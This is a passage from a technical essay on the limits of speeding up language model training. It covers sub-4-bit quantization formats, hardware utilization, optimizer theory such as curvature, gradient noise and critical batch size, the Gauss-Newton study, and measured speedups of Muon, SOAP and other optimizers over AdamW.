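BBQ's lead over QuEST, the strongest earlier method in the Llama experiments, shrank as the models grew. Between 95 million and 300 million parameters, it fell from 0.13 to 0.09 nats at 2 bits and from 0.033 to 0.010 nats at 4 bits. QuEST tries to keep the rounding error small, so BBQ's success confirms that a smaller error per number does not always mean a better model. BBQ's larger rounding error does make it unsuitable for rounding a finished model, whose weights can no longer adapt.

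Yang and Aamodt attribute the gain to entropy, which measures how evenly a method uses its available values. QuEST's 2-bit weights reached at most about 1.93 bits of entropy, and BBQ's reached 1.98. Their own tests cast doubt on this explanation. Without the Hadamard transform, BBQ's entropy was slightly higher, but its perplexity rose from 31.3 to 35.8, about as bad as QuEST's. With 1-bit numbers, both methods had the maximum entropy of 1 bit, yet BBQ performed far better. BBQ's rounding step uses a smoother function in the backward pass, which may matter more than entropy.

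### Starting in full precision

A developer who wants a model with very few bits can also train it at full precision first and round it only for the last part of the run. *ParetoQ*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, compared 1-bit to 4-bit training on models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. According to Veldanda, it found that using full precision for about 90 percent of the training budget and low precision for the rest produced better models than training in low precision from the start. Models with 2 bits or fewer also needed more tokens in the low-precision phase before they stopped improving.

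This helps developers who want models that are cheap to run, but it limits how much such formats can cut training costs. If nine-tenths of a 90-hour run stays in BF16, the low-bit phase takes 9 hours. Even removing those 9 hours would make the run only 1.11 times as fast.

Other groups have trained ternary models from scratch. The Spectra models have 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and Microsoft later trained the 2-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58 2B4T on 4 trillion tokens. Results from a second Spectra series indicate that ternary models gain more from additional data than from additional parameters. If so, a ternary model should train on more tokens per parameter than a full-precision one. That suits developers who want a small model and have plenty of text, but it does not reduce the cost of training.

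Comparisons between ternary and full-precision models are easy to get wrong. A developer reported that a ternary model with 60,000 parameters, combining three types of layer, beat a full-precision transformer of the same size by 22 percent in perplexity. Veldanda repeated the comparison in 98 runs on a laptop, with three random seeds for most settings. With 16 million bytes of training text, the loss of full-precision transformers varied by 22.6 percent depending only on how the parameters were split between depth and width. The architecture with three types of layer had no clear advantage over the best of these transformers.

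In Veldanda's results, the increase in loss from ternary weights also depends on the length of training. For the shallowest transformer, ternary weights raised the loss by 21 percent after 16 million bytes and by 5 percent after 130 million. For a recurrent model, the increase grew from 25 to 28 percent. The two architectures are not strictly comparable, because the transformers kept 11 to 22 percent of their parameters in full precision and the recurrent model kept less than 2 percent. A 60,000-parameter model is also too small to predict the size of these effects in a large one.

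*TernaryLM* shows how a low-bit model can look better than it is. Nargund and Shukla trained ternary and FP32 models on only 12.9 million tokens of children's stories, repeated 15 times. The FP32 model clearly overfitted, with a perplexity of 8.1 on the training text and 28.25 on new text. The ternary model was far worse on new text, with perplexities of 55.7 and 58.42, but the researchers take the small difference between those two figures as evidence that ternary weights prevent overfitting.

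Veldanda also tested the schedule that ParetoQ recommends. Training in full precision for 90 percent of the budget and in ternary for the rest beat ternary training from scratch, but only when the learning rate in the second phase was about 10 times the peak in the first. With a conventional, lower rate, the schedule did 15.3 percent worse. A ternary weight changes only when its master copy crosses a threshold, so steps that are too small may leave most weights unchanged. Veldanda did not tune the learning rate for the run from scratch, so the size of the schedule's advantage is uncertain.

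### Gradients below four bits

None of these experiments sped up the backward pass, which does two-thirds of the multiplications in a linear layer. No one appears to have published a language model pretraining run with gradients below 4 bits. NVFP4 is therefore the lowest precision with evidence at scale, and the largest NVFP4 run is Nemotron 3 Ultra.

A rough calculation shows why gradients are the harder part. Gradients need unbiased rounding, and stochastic rounding adds much more noise when the available values are far apart. Take ternary gradients in blocks of 16 numbers, with the scale set to the largest magnitude in the block, M. Stochastic rounding turns a number x into ±M with probability |x|/M and otherwise into zero. Its expected squared error is

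M|x| − x²

For normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1, M averages about 2.1 and |x| about 0.8, so the error is roughly 0.7. Panferov and colleagues measured an error of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding to NVFP4, so ternary gradients would have about 30 times as much noise.

Chmiel and colleagues' formula gives the progress of a training step as r²/(r² + 1) of what it would be without noise, where r is the ratio of gradient to noise. If r is 3 in a 4-bit run, a step makes 90 percent of the noise-free progress. With 30 times the noise variance, r² falls from 9 to 0.3, and a step makes only 23 percent. Using 3-bit gradients with seven evenly spaced values raises the noise variance to more than three times that of NVFP4, and a step makes a little over 70 percent.

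Averaging over more tokens per step would reduce the noise but would require proportionally more compute. A method like MS-EDEN might lower the noise at 3 or 2 bits as it does at 4, but its correction factor would have to compensate for much larger errors.

### What another halving would save

The table continues the example of the 90-hour run, supposing that all these problems had solutions and that a chip ran 2-bit multiplications at twice the 4-bit rate and 1-bit multiplications at twice the 2-bit rate. The last column shows the average share of the chip's peak speed that the run uses, assuming the multiplications themselves run at the peak rate.

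| Format of the multiplications | Multiplications | Everything else | Total | Speedup over the row above | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 60 h | 30 h | 90 h | | 67% |
| FP8 | 30 h | 30 h | 60 h | 1.50 | 50% |
| FP4 | 15 h | 30 h | 45 h | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2-bit (hypothetical) | 7.5 h | 30 h | 37.5 h | 1.20 | 20% |
| 1-bit (hypothetical) | 3.75 h | 30 h | 33.75 h | 1.11 | 11% |

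A 2-bit format would make the 4-bit run 1.2 times as fast, but Yang and Aamodt's results suggest that it would need to be four to six times as fast to be worthwhile. No format could make the run more than 1.5 times as fast unless the other 30 hours also shrank.

Even a doubled rate is optimistic, because parts of the multiplication hardware shrink less than the numbers do. Multiplying two 1-bit numbers takes a single logic gate, but the chip must then add the results. A sum of 4,096 products, each +1 or −1, has 4,097 possible values and needs 13 bits. With 4-bit integers, the same sum needs about 19. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit inputs therefore shortens the sum by less than a third, and the adders take up most of the circuit.

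Scale factors take up a larger share of the data as precision falls. An 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit per number, which is 11 percent of the storage at 4 bits, 20 percent at 2 bits and 33 percent at 1 bit. Going from 4 bits to 1 would therefore reduce data movement by a factor of 3 instead of 4. Sharing each scale among more numbers requires fewer scales but fits each number less closely.

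Yang and Aamodt avoid most of this overhead by using one scale for all the inputs of a layer. The chip must then compute the root mean square of the whole tensor before rounding, which causes a delay similar to that of NVFP4's tensor-wide scale. For finished models, they replace this value with an average stored during training.

Chip makers would also have to build the new formats. BBQ's 1-bit, 2-bit and 3-bit values all fit into FP4, and Blackwell chips run them as FP4 today, so the bits saved don't speed up the arithmetic. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises speed in NVFP4, not in a shorter format. Researchers can simulate shorter formats in software, but chip makers need a reason to devote chip area to them, and experiments so far have provided one only for running finished models.

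### Dettmers and Fu on what hardware has left

Dettmers now applies his argument about quantization to hardware as a whole. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he writes that he left quantization research in August 2024 partly because efficiency research was reaching diminishing returns. In a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. After that, he says, chip makers added features that could each be added only once: 16-bit precision, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, faster memory, better ways of moving data within the chip, 8-bit precision and finally 4-bit precision.

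Dettmers expects no further gains because moving data limits computing speed. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but numbers still have to travel from memory to the circuits that multiply them, and larger memories are farther away and slower. He says memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area. A designer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but the memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough. New number formats would therefore only trade memory use against computing speed. He expects improvements in how chips work together within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

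NormalFloat illustrates the tradeoff. It spreads its values so that each is used about equally often, which makes good use of 4 bits of memory, but chips cannot multiply NormalFloat numbers directly. When Yang and Aamodt measured how fast models process a prompt, a model in NormalFloat was slower than one in FP16. BBQ was about 40 percent faster than FP16, so the tradeoff is less strict than Dettmers suggests, but BBQ avoided the problem by mapping its values onto formats that chips already support.

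The essay gives no measurements for the claim about 2018. It also relies on Dettmers's earlier research on the best number formats, which was about rounding finished models and so cannot show which formats are best for training. Below 4 bits, however, his conclusion agrees with the experiments and arithmetic above.

Dan Fu, who leads the team writing low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days with an essay titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Fu argues that better software, hardware designed together with it, and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused speed. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 had been trained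 on older chips, so they did not yet show what the newest hardware could do.

The 20 percent figure depends on which format's peak speed is used. Meta reported 390 teraflops per chip for its largest Llama 4 model, which it trained in FP8. That is 20 percent of the NVIDIA H100's FP8 peak of 1,979 teraflops, but 39 percent of its BF16 peak of 989 teraflops. Part of the unused capacity exists only because shorter formats raise the peak more than they raise the speed of a real run. In the table above, utilization falls from 67 to 33 percent between BF16 and FP4, although the software is no worse.

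The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026) brought the two researchers together. Dettmers again stressed data movement, and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused. Their positions are closer than their essays' titles suggest, because Dettmers is talking mainly about how fast future chips can become and Fu about how well developers use the chips they have. Data movement limits both, and it is unclear how much of it better software can avoid. Hu's 4-bit software, which combined rounding steps to reduce trips to memory, is evidence that software can avoid some of it.

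Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would halve training time, a much larger gain than the factor of 1.2 from a hypothetical 2-bit format. But utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so a run at 20 percent can speed up at most fivefold, and data movement puts the practical limit well below that. Four-bit training is the last item on Dettmers's list, so it doesn't count as a further gain, and NVIDIA's large models of 2026 have already begun to use it.

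## What limits the speedup an optimizer can give

Number formats can't go below one bit, but the number of tokens an optimizer needs has no minimum that is as easy to find. Any limit has to come from the two things that slow every optimizer down. The loss is far steeper in some directions than in others, and each batch of text gives only a noisy estimate of the slope.

### Uneven curvature

The first obstacle already appears in a loss with two variables:

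L = ½(100x² + y²)

The loss has its minimum at zero and a curvature of 100 along x and 1 along y, so the gradient is (100x, y). Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η at every step. If η is above 0.02, x overshoots zero by more each step and training diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 percent per step and takes 459 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01.

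Newton's method gets both variables to zero in a single step by dividing each component of the gradient by its curvature. In general, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, H would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up more than a million gigabytes in FP32, so every practical optimizer uses an approximation.

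AdamW's approximation rescales each weight separately. That is enough if x and y are single weights, but a steep direction can also be a mixture of weights. Suppose x = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and y = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Both weights then have the same curvature, 50.5, so rescaling them separately doesn't help. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.9, the gradient is (5.95, 4.05). AdamW would lower both weights by similar amounts, although w₂ has to rise to reach the minimum.

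### Noise in the gradient

Now suppose the gradient measured on a single example has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 in each component. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the standard deviation to 10/√B. The table shows how many steps each method takes to bring y from 1 to a typical distance of 0.01 from the minimum. Gradient descent starts at η = 0.01 and lowers its learning rate when that helps average out the noise. The other method divides by the curvature and averages over all its steps.

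| Examples per batch | Steps, gradient descent | Steps, dividing by curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10,200 | 10,000 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | about 490 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 460 | 1 | 460 |

Dividing by the curvature takes a million examples in every row. Knowing the curvature cannot reduce this number, because locating the minimum to within 0.01 when each example has an error of 10 takes (10/0.01)², or a million, examples. With batches of 100, gradient descent needs about 10,000 steps to average out the noise, and its slow progress along y adds only about 200 more. With batches of a million, the noise is almost gone, so the number of steps depends almost entirely on the slow progress along y.

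Correcting for curvature can even hurt when batches are small. To speed up a shallow direction by a factor of 100, the optimizer has to multiply that component of the gradient by 100, which also multiplies its noise by 100.

A real network is less extreme than the first row suggests. It has directions of every steepness, and training has made little progress along some of the shallow ones by the end of the run. Better curvature information can still reduce the number of tokens needed along those directions, which may be why Wen and colleagues measured gains of 1.1 to 1.4 instead of 1.02.

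### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

The leading matrix-based optimizers all go after uneven curvature, including the mixtures of weights that AdamW misses. In the formulas below, G is the gradient for a whole weight matrix W, not for a layer's output as before. Shampoo, from 2018, keeps two running averages, one for the rows of G and one for its columns:

P ← βP + (1 − β)GGᵀ

Q ← βQ + (1 − β)GᵀG

W ← W − η · P^(−1/4) · G · Q^(−1/4)

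An entry of P is large when the gradients of two rows tend to rise and fall together. If w₁ and w₂ from the example were the two entries of a column, their gradients would usually have the same sign, and the eigenvectors of P would point roughly along the sum of the two weights, which is the steep direction, and their difference, which is the shallow one. The method uses fourth roots because P and Q each grow with the square of the gradient, so dividing by the fourth root of both divides the update by the gradient's typical size once. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, P and Q together have 34 million entries, which is manageable.

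SOAP combines this with AdamW:

1. Find the eigenvectors of P and Q.
2. Rotate the gradient so that these eigenvectors become the coordinate axes.
3. Apply AdamW's rescaling to each entry of the rotated gradient.
4. Rotate the result back and update the weights.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that SOAP is identical to AdamW if the eigenvectors already lie along the axes. SOAP also uses more memory, storing about six extra numbers per weight for a square weight matrix, compared with two for AdamW.

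Muon stores only one, a running sum M of past gradients. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strong M is in each direction. Muon replaces all of the singular values with 1:

M ← βM + G

W ← W − η · UVᵀ

A direction whose gradients are 100 times weaker than another's therefore gets an equally large update. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), by Essential AI, derives the rule another way. Among all updates whose largest singular value is at most 1, UVᵀ lowers the loss fastest for a given gradient.

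Muon is also what remains of Shampoo without the averaging. If P = GGᵀ and Q = GᵀG for the current gradient alone, then P^(−1/4) is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and Q^(−1/4) is VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, so that

P^(−1/4) · G · Q^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) · Σ · Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

This close relationship makes it less surprising that Wen and colleagues found nearly the same speedup for all matrix-based optimizers.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton-Schulz iteration. It scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1 and then applies a polynomial several times. One common choice is

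p(s) = 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

Matrix multiplications alone can apply this to every singular value s at once. After five rounds, singular values of 0.5, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.003 become 1.00, 0.96, 0.31 and 0.10, so the smallest values remain well below 1.

How much this matters depends on how many directions are that weak. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) trained models of 77 million to 354 million parameters using only the strongest directions in each update. Keeping the strongest half worked almost as well as keeping every direction. Keeping a quarter made training 10 to 20 percent less token-efficient, and keeping a tenth made it about 50 percent less token-efficient.

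They then tracked the singular values in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The typical value fell with roughly the fourth root of model size in most layers, but almost in proportion to model size in some late layers. If these trends continue, going from 2.8 billion to a trillion parameters would shrink the singular values about 4-fold in most layers and up to 280-fold in the worst one. Five rounds would then no longer be enough for those late layers. This is one way an optimizer's advantage could fade as models grow, even without a fundamental limit. Adding rounds would fix the problem, since each one doubles the smallest singular values and about eight more would make up for a 280-fold drop.

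### Trading steps for tokens

None of these updates reduces the noise in a batch. Only averaging over more tokens does that, either in one large batch or over many steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how the two compare. The calculation is the one that Chmiel and colleagues later applied to rounding noise, except that the noise now comes from the choice of examples and shrinks as the batch size B grows. At the best learning rate, a step of plain gradient descent achieves a fraction

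1 / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg)

of the progress it would make without noise. Here g is the true gradient, and Σ now stands for the covariance of the gradients of single examples. B_noise is called the noise scale. A batch of that size makes half the noise-free progress.

Suppose that a run without noise would take S_min steps and that B_noise stays constant. With batch size B, each of those steps has to be replaced by 1 + B_noise/B noisy ones, so the number of steps S and the number of examples E = B · S are

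S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B)

E = S_min(B + B_noise)

With very small batches, E approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min · B_noise. Dividing S by S_min and E by E_min gives

S/S_min − 1 = B_noise/B

E/E_min − 1 = B/B_noise

and the product of the two is

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps (E_min/S_min), which in this derivation equals the noise scale. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum of each. Much smaller batches save few further examples, and much larger ones save few further steps.

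The derivation assumes a quadratic loss, a perfectly tuned learning rate and progress that depends only on the next step. McCandlish and colleagues still found that the trade-off curve fitted most of their training runs well, in image recognition, language modeling and games. Their simplified measure of the noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale usually grew at least tenfold during training, as the true gradient shrank. Language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale when they reached the same loss.

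An optimizer that handles curvature better needs fewer steps when there is no noise, so S_min falls. If E_min stays the same, the critical batch size rises. The next table compares two hypothetical optimizers that both need at least 20 billion tokens. The old one needs at least 10,000 steps and the new one at least 2,000, so their critical batch sizes are 2 million and 10 million tokens, respectively.

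| Batch size | Old: steps | Old: tokens | New: steps | New: tokens | Token speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50,000 | 25 billion | 42,000 | 21 billion | 1.19 |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 40 billion | 12,000 | 24 billion | 1.67 |
| 8 million | 12,500 | 100 billion | 4,500 | 36 billion | 2.78 |

The same pair of optimizers thus gives a speedup anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on the batch size. At 8 million tokens per batch, the speedup is 2.78, but the new optimizer uses more tokens in total than the old one does at half a million per batch, so a high speedup does not imply low token use. A developer who can wait longer for training to finish would do better to keep the old optimizer and use smaller batches.

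Experiments support the direction of this effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes for Adam and K-FAC (which approximates the curvature of each layer) than for gradient descent with momentum. Essential AI reports that Muon's token savings over AdamW did not shrink as batches grew to 16 million tokens. Khona and colleagues trained with Muon and SOAP on batches of up to 100 million tokens.

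In mixture-of-experts models, a batch can be above the critical size for some weights and below it for others. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 16 million tokens gives each expert half a million on average, while the shared attention layers process all 16 million. Khona and colleagues therefore expect larger batches to hurt the shared layers first.

### Worst-case limits

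Optimization theory offers a different way to study how fast an optimizer can be. Theorists fix a class of loss functions, let the optimizer choose the points where it computes gradients, and work out how many gradients even the best method needs on the hardest function in the class.

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin founded this approach with a book published in 1983. For smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minima to get stuck in, the answer with exact gradients is proportional to

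R · √(K/ε)

where R is the starting distance from the minimum, K the largest curvature and ε the remaining excess loss. Reducing the excess loss 100-fold takes 10 times as many gradients. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a form of momentum, achieves this rate, so no method that uses only gradients can beat it by more than a constant factor on every such function.

Neural networks are not convex, and their gradients are noisy. Without convexity, even finding a point near the lowest loss can be intractable, so theorists settle for a point where the slope is at most ε. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that in the worst case any method needs a number of gradients proportional to

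Δ · K · σ²/ε⁴

where Δ is the starting loss above the minimum and σ the noise in one gradient. Halving the slope takes 16 times as many gradients. The proof requires that the noise average out to zero, that its variance and the curvature have an upper limit, and that the number of parameters can be as large as necessary.

In the hardest functions used in the proof, the gradient shows which parameter to change next only after the optimizer has found all the previous ones. The optimizer must find about ΔK/ε² parameters. Noise hides the next parameter in most gradient requests, so finding each one takes about σ²/ε² requests. Multiplying these two numbers gives the bound. For convex functions, the requests needed to overcome noise are added to those needed to move downhill instead of multiplying them.

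Curvature information helps somewhat. In *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020) let the optimizer also request noisy estimates of second derivatives. If these derivatives change smoothly too, the number of requests needed grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴. Estimates of third and higher derivatives don't improve this further. The table shows the factor by which the number of requests grows when the target slope is ten times smaller.

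| Derivatives available | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10,000 |
| First and second | 32 | 1,000 |
| First to third | 22 | 1,000 |

A method can make even the step from 10,000 to 1,000 using gradients without second derivatives, if it can evaluate the same batch at two points and if each batch's gradient changes smoothly between them.

These results describe how the number of requests grows as ε shrinks, but only up to a constant factor that the theorems leave open. A fivefold speedup would fit inside that constant, so the results don't set a ceiling on token speedups. The 2019 bound implies that plain stochastic gradient descent is as good as any method can be in the worst case, yet developers train language models with AdamW because it works much better on these models.

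The constants K and σ also depend on the units in which the optimizer measures distance. In the two-variable example, K is 100, but rescaling x by a factor of 10 turns the loss into ½(x² + y²) and lowers K to 1. Matrix-based optimizers try to find such a rescaling during training, while the worst-case analysis covers functions for which none exists. There is no reason to think that a language model's loss resembles those functions, so the bounds neither rule out a large speedup on real models nor make one more likely.

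### Changing the exponent

For forecasts, it matters more whether an optimizer can change how fast the loss falls as training gets longer. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss that more data could remove is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and β is about 0.37 in the refit. An optimizer that only lowers B gives the same token speedup at every run length, while one that raises β gives a speedup that grows with run length. For example, a new optimizer with a β of 0.40 that only matched the old one at a billion tokens would be 1.8 times as token-efficient in a run that takes the old one a trillion tokens, and 2.2 times in one that takes 10 trillion.

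In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) proved that such a change is possible in a simplified model of training. The model is linear, and the j-th feature of its inputs has a typical size of j^(−a), so a few features are strong and a long tail of others are ever weaker. Training on such data produces power laws much like those of real language models.

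Ordinary momentum averages past gradients over a fixed number of steps. In this model, it has the same exponents as plain gradient descent. The new method, DANA, averages over a window that grows in proportion to the number of steps so far. To keep training stable, it also lowers the learning rate applied to this average. One version bases the reduction on the number of parameters, and another bases it on the number of steps.

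The gain follows from a formula that converts t steps of DANA into the number of steps that gradient descent would need. For the second version, with its best setting, this number grows almost as

t^(2 − 1/(2a))

With a = 1, this is nearly t^1.5. Until the model's limited size stops the loss from falling, a run 100 times as long makes as much progress as a run about 1,000 times as long would without the improvement. The improvement exists only if a is above ½, meaning the weak features fade quickly enough. It is an open question whether any optimizer can improve the exponent when a is below ½.

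This all happens with small batches, so it qualifies the lesson of the two-variable example. With a long tail of weak features, there are always some directions in which training has made hardly any progress, and a better optimizer can speed up progress in them even when the gradients are noisy. This speedup is consistent with the worst-case bounds because power-law data are far easier than the chains used to prove them.

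There is little practical evidence that optimizers can improve the exponent. Ferbach and colleagues also trained language models with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and DANA again had a better exponent than gradient descent. But for current models, the relevant comparison is with AdamW on transformers. In simulations of the simplified model, Adam had about the same exponent as gradient descent, and the paper cites earlier evidence that Adam's advantage in real training is mostly in the constants. Wen and colleagues found that speedups over AdamW shrank as models grew, whereas a better exponent would make them increase.

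### The Gauss-Newton study

Theory thus doesn't settle how much gain remains. A direct way to estimate it is to build an optimizer with far better curvature information, regardless of how much compute it needs. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, using the Gauss-Newton method on models of 45 million and 150 million parameters.

The matrix of second derivatives has two parts. One comes from how the loss curves as the model's outputs change, and the other from how the outputs curve as the weights change. The Gauss-Newton method keeps only the first. This part never has negative curvature, so dividing the gradient by it cannot point the update in a direction that increases the loss. Unlike Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, the full Gauss-Newton method includes interactions between weights in different layers.

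For 150 million parameters, this matrix would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. The researchers avoided storing it by solving an equivalent problem at each step:

1. Replace the model with a linear approximation around its current weights.
2. Replace the loss with a quadratic approximation, which turns the whole problem into a bowl with a single minimum.
3. Run many steps of Muon on this bowl, with small batches of about 131,000 tokens, to get close to its minimum.
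4. Test several distances between the old weights and the new ones on the true loss, and move to the best.

All the tokens from the third step count as one batch. In the first experiment, each optimizer trained the 150-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.25, using batches so large that larger ones would have saved almost no further steps.

| Optimizer | Tokens per batch | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Total tokens |
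|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

The full method needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. The layerwise version, which ignores interactions between layers, needed 3.7 times fewer, although the paper's text gives 3.4. A third version used the exact loss instead of the quadratic approximation and did no better in a separate test. Most of the shortfall of existing optimizers at these batch sizes therefore comes from their rough estimates of curvature within each layer. This is encouraging for practical methods because they already work layer by layer.

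The last column shows how far these runs are from normal training. The compute-optimal amount of training data for this model is about 3 billion tokens, and every run in the table used at least three times that much.

When Abreu and colleagues trained with each optimizer on the same 3 billion tokens, how much a better optimizer helped depended on the batch size, as the trade-off formula predicts. Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens, but Gauss-Newton was clearly better with larger ones. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in only about 20 updates, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW still did slightly better, reaching 3.4, with batches of 1.2 million tokens, so even the most accurate curvature information in the study did not quite make up for the inefficiency of 120-million-token batches.

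The method's design also kept it from showing much of a gain in tokens. Its third step runs Muon with small batches on an approximation of the model, so Abreu and colleagues treat small-batch Muon on the real model as the best result the method could achieve. They expect this limit but have not proved it. Still, it means that the lack of a gain over SOAP at ordinary batch sizes is not evidence that exact curvature would be useless there. They also suspect that the third step did not fully reach the minimum, in which case a more exact solution might do better.

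The 5.4-fold figure is thus a potential reduction in sequential steps, and it doesn't count the smaller steps inside each one. With 240 million tokens per batch, each of the 54 steps contains about 1,800 small Muon steps run one after another, or almost 100,000 in total, so the method as implemented does not shorten training. It was about 1.5 times slower than standard training, and some runs took 15 to 30 days. Saving time would require a way to compute nearly the same update directly.

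Such an optimizer would mainly help developers who have more chips than they can use at the critical batch size. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run processed 10 trillion tokens in batches of about 6 million tokens, or about 1.7 million steps. If a new optimizer tolerated batches ten times as large without needing more tokens, ten times as many chips could finish the run in about a tenth of the time, and the bill for chip time would stay the same.

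## Measured optimizer speedups as models grow

The Gauss-Newton study examined how well an optimizer could perform if the amount of computation it needed hardly mattered. For optimizers that are practical to run, measured speedups differ widely between studies. The papers that introduced these optimizers report speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for SOAP, 2 times for Muon and 3 times for Dion, a relative of Muon. Wen and colleagues, who collected these claims, tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers equally carefully and found no speedup above about 1.4 times.

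The researchers trained Llama-type models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, weight decay or batch size. They kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until no change did. As model size increased, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted those values from the smaller runs.

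### How a weak baseline doubles a speedup

Several of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. For a network of about 100 million parameters, that recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the peak learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best value they found for the 130-million-parameter model was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

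AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so if the rate is far too low, the weights move too little before the training tokens run out. A new optimizer that differed from AdamW only in doubling every update would have no real advantage, because halving its learning rate would turn it back into AdamW. But if both ran at the same low rate, the new one would end with a lower loss and look like an improvement.

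The scaling law gives an estimate of how much a poorly tuned baseline can inflate a measured speedup. With the refitted constants, it predicts a loss of 3.29 nats for a model with 130 million parameters trained on 2.6 billion tokens, and 3.51 nats for the same model trained on half as many. If poor settings raise AdamW's loss by 0.22 nats, a method that only matches well-tuned AdamW will appear twice as fast, because it reaches 3.51 nats with half the tokens.

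Smaller tuning mistakes also matter. In one search, a longer warmup (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the same law, that drop is equivalent to training on about 13 percent more tokens, which is more than Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters.

A fair comparison requires tuning each optimizer's settings separately. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (a matrix-based optimizer), and 0.6 for Lion (which uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient).

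A comparison with a tuned baseline can still be misleading. Sophia is an optimizer that estimates the curvature for each weight. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate for comparison, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled text. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the text properly, Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters.

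### Larger models and longer runs

The speedup of the matrix-based optimizers fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew, but at a fixed model size it rose with the number of training tokens. Muon was the best of them at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP and Kron benefit from keeping a running average of squared gradients, which Muon doesn't do.

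At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW also had a speedup of about 1.1, though it is a much simpler method. It is AdamW with a different form of momentum, and it uses no matrix operations. Neither Muon nor NAdamW had a higher average benchmark score than AdamW. After 193 billion tokens, the average over ten tests was 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW.

Wen and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio would end with a slightly higher loss under Muon than under AdamW. That model would be almost six times the size of their largest, and the prediction depends on very small differences in loss. At 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens, a speedup of 1.1 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.01 nats.

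Their predicted settings for AdamW at this size came within 0.003 nats of the loss from a full search, a difference equivalent to 2 to 3 percent of the tokens. They describe no such check for Muon, so its true speedup could be somewhat higher. An error of this kind is too small to explain the decline from 1.4 to 1.1, but it could explain a crossover at 7 billion parameters.

### Why another benchmark found different winners

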